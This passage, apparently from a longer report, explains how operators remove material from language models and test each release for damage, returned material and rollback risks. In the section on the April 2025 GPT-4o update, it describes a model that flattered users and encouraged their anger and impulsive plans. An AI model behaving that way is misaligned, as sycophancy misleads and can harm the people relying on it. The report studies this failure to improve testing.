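A developer that publishes its weights can replace the file on its own page but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, reported that Apertus had passed four million downloads within a year. Some of these were surely repeat downloads or copies that nobody uses any more, but no developer could contact everyone who still uses a copy.

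Swiss AI "strongly" advises users to download new weights every six months. Anyone who doesn't keeps the old model, along with everything that people have since asked the developers to remove. Removals reach users of unofficial conversions only after somebody converts the new release. One such conversion, *Apertus 1.5 8B*, is text-only and works with popular programs for running models on one's own computer.

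A downloadable filter would also depend on users' cooperation. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Apertus*, quotes a usage policy that promised to regularly provide a file of hash values, short codes calculated from the text to be blocked. Users could apply the file to the model's answers without seeing a readable list of names. According to the official pages for both versions of the model, no output filter is available, and the newer version relies on filtered training data and new weights instead.

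Copies of the old model can weaken removals from the new release. Using both versions, *TRACE* (2026) exactly reconstructed 51% of the removed samples after an approximate removal method, and 5% even after full retraining.

CNIL recommends that developers encourage people with earlier versions to delete or replace them. This may help the man with the invented prison term, since a company that runs an old copy has its own reasons to avoid making false accusations. It will do little for the woman whose face appears in sexual pictures, because people who want to make them have no reason to update. The developer can dependably remove knowledge of the nerve agent instructions only before publishing the weights.

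## Testing each release for damage and for returned material

Editing the weights, rebuilding the model or even just changing a filter produces a new release. The operator then has to check that the latest removals work, that earlier ones still hold, and that the model hasn't lost anything it should have kept.

### Four groups of tests

A regression test checks at each release that something still works as it did before. An operator that has to maintain removals needs four groups of tests, shown here for the man with the invented prison term.

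| Group | Example | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| New removals | Who is he, and what does he do? | The answer mentions prison |
| Earlier removals | The same questions at every later release | The claim returns after an edit made for someone else |
| Neighbouring material | Where does he work? What was his namesake convicted of? How do courts punish fraud? | A wrong employer, a namesake's real conviction denied, or a refusal to discuss fraud |
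| General ability | Mathematics, translation, computer code, ordinary conversation | Worse answers on subjects unrelated to him |

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything would pass the tests for new and earlier removals, and an unedited model would pass the other two groups of tests. The man's case counts as a new removal for one release and as an earlier removal for every later release.

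Changes outside the weights are also a reason to repeat the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically testing a fixed set of important cases and past failures after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after major updates to the document collection. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat the false claim after a change to its search ranking, even if its weights stay the same. Xu and colleagues also warn in their survey that suppressed material can return after later fine-tuning or compression, so the operator has to test the exact version it ships.

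### Right before, wrong now

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose the old release answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new release gets 40 of the 200 that the old one got wrong right, but it fails 40 that the old one answered correctly. Both score 80%, but the new release gives 40 wrong answers where the old one was right. If those 40 questions are about the man's profession or his town, the edit has probably damaged neighbouring material.

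Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such losses negative flips. They compared old and new versions of open models with seven to nine billion weights. Across five updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old versions had solved. In another test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

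These were full version updates, which change far more than a removal does, but they show why an operator should compare releases question by question. The operator should also run the old release twice and count the answers that differ through random sampling alone. Only flips beyond that number are evidence of damage.

Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions most at risk of a flip back to the old model. The old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, so accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three cases they discuss, by 1.8 points. An operator handling removal requests has another reason to avoid this repair, because the old model may still contain the removed material.

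### Thirty million answers

The $3/n$ rule for checking a complaint also applies to a removal, so the operator needs about 3,000 clean answers to show that the material appears in fewer than 0.1% of answers. Testing 10,000 removals this way takes 30 million answers per release. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a price of $0.01 to $1.00 for one trial of an AI agent. A short chatbot answer may cost less, but at one cent each, 30 million answers would cost $300,000, or over $15 million a year with weekly releases.

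Ordinary test collections are much smaller. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an application whose test bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios over more than 20 internal releases. A busy operator could add that many removals in a day.

Large numbers of tests also produce false alarms. No person can read 30 million answers, so a program has to judge them, and it may misread a statement that the man "served four years" on the town council. If the whole test wrongly fails 5% of successful removals, 1,000 of them will produce about 50 false alarms. If another ten removals have failed and the test catches them all, the operator will have about 60 alarms, and five out of six will be false.

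Repeating the 60 tests with new answers would reduce the 50 false alarms to two or three if the errors were independent. But a program that misreads "served" once will probably misread it again, so a person should read the answers that triggered each remaining alarm. The operator could also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real failures or have to generate more answers.

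### Spending fewer answers

The operator can avoid most of the testing work by testing severe cases thoroughly and minor ones lightly. For example, a hypothetical operator might test a different quarter of the minor cases at each release, in rotation.

| Severity | Removals | Tested per release | Answers for each | Total answers | Upper bound on each rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 200 | 3,000 | 600,000 | 0.1% |
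| Moderate | 1,800 | 1,800 | 300 | 540,000 | 1% |
| Minor | 8,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 10% |

The total is 1.2 million answers, 4% of the original number. The nerve agent instructions and the sexual pictures would be severe cases, the prison term a moderate one and the lyric a minor one.

If all 60,000 answers about minor removals are clean, the average rate for the 2,000 tested removals is below about 0.005%, but the songwriter's own lyric could still appear in up to 10% of answers. Because minor removals are tested in rotation, one that fails at a random point in the cycle goes unnoticed for 1.5 releases on average and three at worst. The operator can reduce the delay by testing a removal earlier if the latest edits concerned similar material, since edits to similar material tend to interfere with each other most.

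The operator can reduce testing further by using prompts that each cover several removals. For example, asking the model to describe a firm's staff tests every removal that concerns someone who works there. However, a question about 20 people produces only a sentence on each, so a clean answer is weaker evidence than a clean answer to a direct question about one of them. The operator can also search all its test answers, including those for general ability, for every lyric and false claim on its list, which takes almost no extra work.

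### Stopping a test early

Checking the results of an ordinary test as they come in, and stopping once they look conclusive, raises the test's error rate because every check is another chance of a false result. Five evenly spaced checks raise a 5% error rate to about 14%.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results. In one kind, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the model reproduces the lyric in at least 0.1% of answers. Each clean answer multiplies the stake by $1/0.999$, and a reproduction reduces it to zero. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A stake of 20 therefore gives 95% confidence that the lyric appears in less than 0.1% of answers.

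The stake takes 2,995 clean answers to reach 20, so the sequential test saves answers only when a removal has failed. If the lyric has returned in 5% of answers, the operator will see the first reproduction after 20 answers on average and can stop there to investigate.

Sequential tests are more useful for neighbouring material and general ability, where people often have to grade the answers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method for deciding whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by no more than a chosen tolerance. A language model first estimates which version answered each question correctly. People then check one question at a time, and SOLD uses their verdicts to correct the estimate until the evidence is strong enough to decide. In tests on a large set of exam questions,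 with Claude Opus 5.5 making the estimates, SOLD led to no wrong decisions. People had to check 5.4 times as many answers when they picked questions at random and ignored the estimates as they did with SOLD.

Zhou and colleagues found that a standard method that focuses on questions where the language model's confidence is low needed up to 14.3 times as many checks as SOLD on the exam questions. A confident estimate can still be wrong, and a method that rarely checks confident estimates takes a long time to rule out such errors.

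SOLD measures an average, so the 40 gains and 40 losses in the earlier example would cancel out and leave a negligible change. An operator should run SOLD separately on neighbouring material and still count the losses.

The betting method can also limit false alarms across many tests. Zhou and colleagues recommend the e-Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for this. Suppose the operator runs 1,000 tests, betting in each against the claim that a removal still works, and wants at most 5% of its alarms to be false on average. It can report $k$ failures only if each has a stake of at least $20{,}000/k$. To report ten failures, it needs a stake of at least 2,000 in each, compared with 20 for a test run on its own. The 5% limit holds even when the tests share prompts.

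### Checking the test itself

Clean answers show that a model doesn't output the lyric, but a requester may want evidence that the training text no longer influences the weights. A common test scores how well the model predicts each removed text and each of a set of comparison texts from outside its training data. The tester then calculates the AUC, the chance that a random removed text scores higher than a random comparison text. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two groups, which many researchers take as a sign of forgetting.

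Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this test on models for which they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A sound test should give the retrained models an AUC near 0.5, and Gulati and Wunder accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55. With summaries of scientific papers, both retrained models scored 0.47. With passages from books, the models scored 0.12 and 0.26, so the test rejected them even though their fine-tuning had left out the removed passages.

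For one of these models, the comparison texts seem to have caused the error. They came from a different pool of books, and when Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused passages from the same pool, the AUC moved from 0.26 to 0.52. A test of the songwriter's lyric should compare it with lyrics of the same period and style that the model has not seen, rather than with random web pages.

A routine update can also look like removal. Gulati and Wunder measured how much worse a model predicted the removed records, on a scale from 0 for the original model to 1 for the retrained one. An update with 200 new records, which deleted nothing, raised the score to 0.13 for the summaries and 0.06 for the books. An operator that finds a shift of this size after an edit can't conclude that the edit caused it.

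Each edited model then had to pass three checks at once. Its AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. It had to move at least halfway towards the retrained model on the removed records, with little movement on the others. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, could rise by at most 10%. On the paper summaries, where the AUC test was valid, the retrained models passed, but no tested version of three approximate methods did, including NPO and gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set.

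Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent would have passed on average AUC alone, but they raised perplexity on retained text at least twelvefold. At another strength, the averages over three runs met the requirements for movement and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both. Users get a single checkpoint, so the operator has to judge that checkpoint on every measure.

Even a detector with an excellent AUC can be almost useless when the cases it looks for are rare. Let $\pi$ be their share, $t$ the share of them that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

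$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A detector with $t=99\%$ and $f=1\%$ flags 99% of failed removals and 1% of sound ones. If half the removals have failed, 99% of its flags are correct. But if ten of 10,000 have failed, it flags about ten real failures and 100 sound removals, so its precision is 9%. Gulati and Wunder found the same problem with detectors that identify training records a developer has deleted. The two best had AUCs above 0.99, but with one deleted record for every 100 others, their projected precision was between 37% and 79%.

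Their models had no more than 1.5 billion weights, and they studied only records added in fine-tuning. A commercial developer can't repeat its original training just to validate a test. It could retrain a small model with and without a set of lyrics, and drop any test that fails on it. Passing on the small model would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the test works on the large one.

### Six minutes to edit, an hour to test

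Testing can take much longer than the edit. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the examples named in a request and weakens related ones from which the model could infer the same fact. It links training examples that share people, relationships or wording. On GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, choosing the related examples took 11 to 33 seconds and updating the model took six to seven minutes. The full audit required 4,464 to 5,376 answers and took 63 to 83 minutes. At that pace, one machine would need about 300 days to produce 30 million answers, so an operator would need about 300 such machines to finish in a day.

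The audit showed how much the edit had missed. When Khan and colleagues removed whole answers about invented authors, editing only the named examples left the target recoverable in 93% of tests, and including related examples reduced this to 47%. When they used questions that a separate language model had written without seeing their templates, and a broader measure of leakage, the figures were 76% and 62%, a much smaller improvement. People who did not design the edit should therefore write part of each release test, and the engineers should not see those questions in advance.

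Results for retained material also depended on how close it was to the removed answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the edited model's answers scored 51 for distant questions and 33 for neighbouring ones. A single score for everything the model should keep would have hidden most of that gap.

The man's request resembles the hardest setting in the study, where the model must forget one fact in an answer and keep the rest. The target was still recoverable in 82% of tests on GPT-2 Medium and 87% on a larger Llama model. His operator should probably keep a filter in place, whatever changes it makes to the weights.

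### Evidence that the operator creates

Requesters rarely see any of these results. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that an operator should also be able to show that it acted on a particular request. Their measure compares the probabilities that the original model $\theta_0$ and the edited model $\theta_u$ give to each token of a text:

$$G=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i)-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_i)\big].$$

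Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th of $T$ tokens, and each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The paper calls a lyric auditable if $G$ is clearly higher for it than for retained text. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested did well on all four criteria: auditability, forgetting, retained knowledge and concealment of the removal from outsiders.

The remedy trains the difference into the model by pushing $G$ towards at least 6 for removed text, which makes each token typically about 400 times less probable, and holding it near zero elsewhere. A second step hides the difference from users. The original model drafts every answer, and if $G$ is too high, the system discards the draft and tries again without the words that raised it.

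Almost every removal can be audited with this method, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A high $G$ shows that the operator lowered the text's probability in the edited model, which the training does directly. It doesn't show that the text's influence is gone. The original model still has the lyric in its weights and still generates the answers, and in practice the edited model only filters them.

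The method can also discard good answers. On a benchmark of news articles, where the removed and retained articles had much in common, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release can pass all its tests and still behave worse in use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of how this happened.

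The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user trial than to the expert testers' concerns, and released the update.

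The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

The update had nothing to do with removal requests, but an operator that combines hundreds of edits takes a similar risk. Each edit may pass its own test, and the damage may appear only when the edits are combined. User ratings would help even less with detecting returned material than they did with sycophancy. If 20 people a month ask about the man with the invented prison term, a trial with 1% of users would include one such question every five months, and that user would probably believe the answer. So the operator has to ask the question itself,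 on the live service.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits how many people a bad version reaches. The operator should set the stopping thresholds before it sees any results, because a team that has worked on a release for weeks will tend to excuse a poor score.

| Stage | Who gets the new version | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Nobody outside the company | Any severe removal fails, or more than 1% of neighbouring answers go from right to wrong beyond normal variation |
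| First day | 1% of users | Refusals of harmless questions rise by half a percentage point, or expert testers report a serious change in behaviour |
| Next three days | 10% of users | Either of the same limits is passed, or a severe removal fails on the live service |
| Full release | Everyone | The same limits, with severe removals tested daily |

If only the man's false claim has returned, the operator can block it with a filter and keep the release. Rolling back to the previous version would repair that one weight edit but undo all the others in the new version. A rollback makes more sense when the damage is broad, as it was with GPT-4o.

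A careless rollback can bring removed material back. Suppose an operator releases checkpoint B on March 8 with the songwriter's lyric removed, and deletes her blocklist entry the same day. On March 10 it discovers that B is bad at arithmetic and restores checkpoint A. A still contains the lyric, and the blocklist no longer keeps it out of the model's output.

The operator can avoid this by giving the weights and the blocklist separate version numbers and rolling back only the weights. It should keep each blocklist entry until it has retired every checkpoint from before the edit. A rollback also must not restore a block that has since been lifted, such as the one on the financial adviser's fraud conviction if the adviser's clients have won the right to read about it.

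Before each release, the operator should also test the previous weights with the current blocklist, because users would get that combination after a rollback. OpenAI needed about a day to restore a version it had run the week before. For the woman whose face appears in sexual pictures, a day without protection is far too long, so urgent blocks must work throughout the switch. Restoring old weights may breach a court order like the one in Munich, so an operator under such an order needs an older version that complies with it.

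### What an outside auditor needs to see

An outside auditor should first identify the exact checkpoint, blocklist, system prompt and any search tools in public use, because test results for a different combination prove little. The operator should supply its passing thresholds, proof that it set them before the tests, and all test answers, including those from failed runs.

The auditor should choose which removals to examine, because an operator would be tempted to offer its best work. If 300 removals drawn at random from the records all pass the auditor's tests, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all recorded removals have failed in a way those tests can detect. For each sampled removal, it needs the request, the decision, the specification, and how often the model produced the material before the change. It should also write some of its own questions and try them on both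 the live service and the model without its filters. Comparing the results shows how much of the protection depends on the filters.

Xu and colleagues propose that operators report separately how many routes to the material they have tested and how many passed. The man's specification has 18 combinations of language, product and model version. If the operator tests 12 and 11 pass, it has tested 67% of the routes and shown that 61% are clean. Reporting only that 92% of tests passed would be accurate but would leave out the six untested combinations.

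To judge whether training data still influences the weights, the auditor also needs the checkpoints from before and after the removal, and evidence that its test is accurate on a retrained control model. With both checkpoints, one of Gulati and Wunder's two best detectors takes only 0.067 seconds per record. However, access to both checkpoints could reveal whose material the operator removed, so the auditor should work on the operator's machines and take away only the results.

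The records can't reveal a request that the operator lost or ignored. To check for this, the auditor could submit some requests itself, with the consent of the people they concern, and see whether the requests appear in the records.
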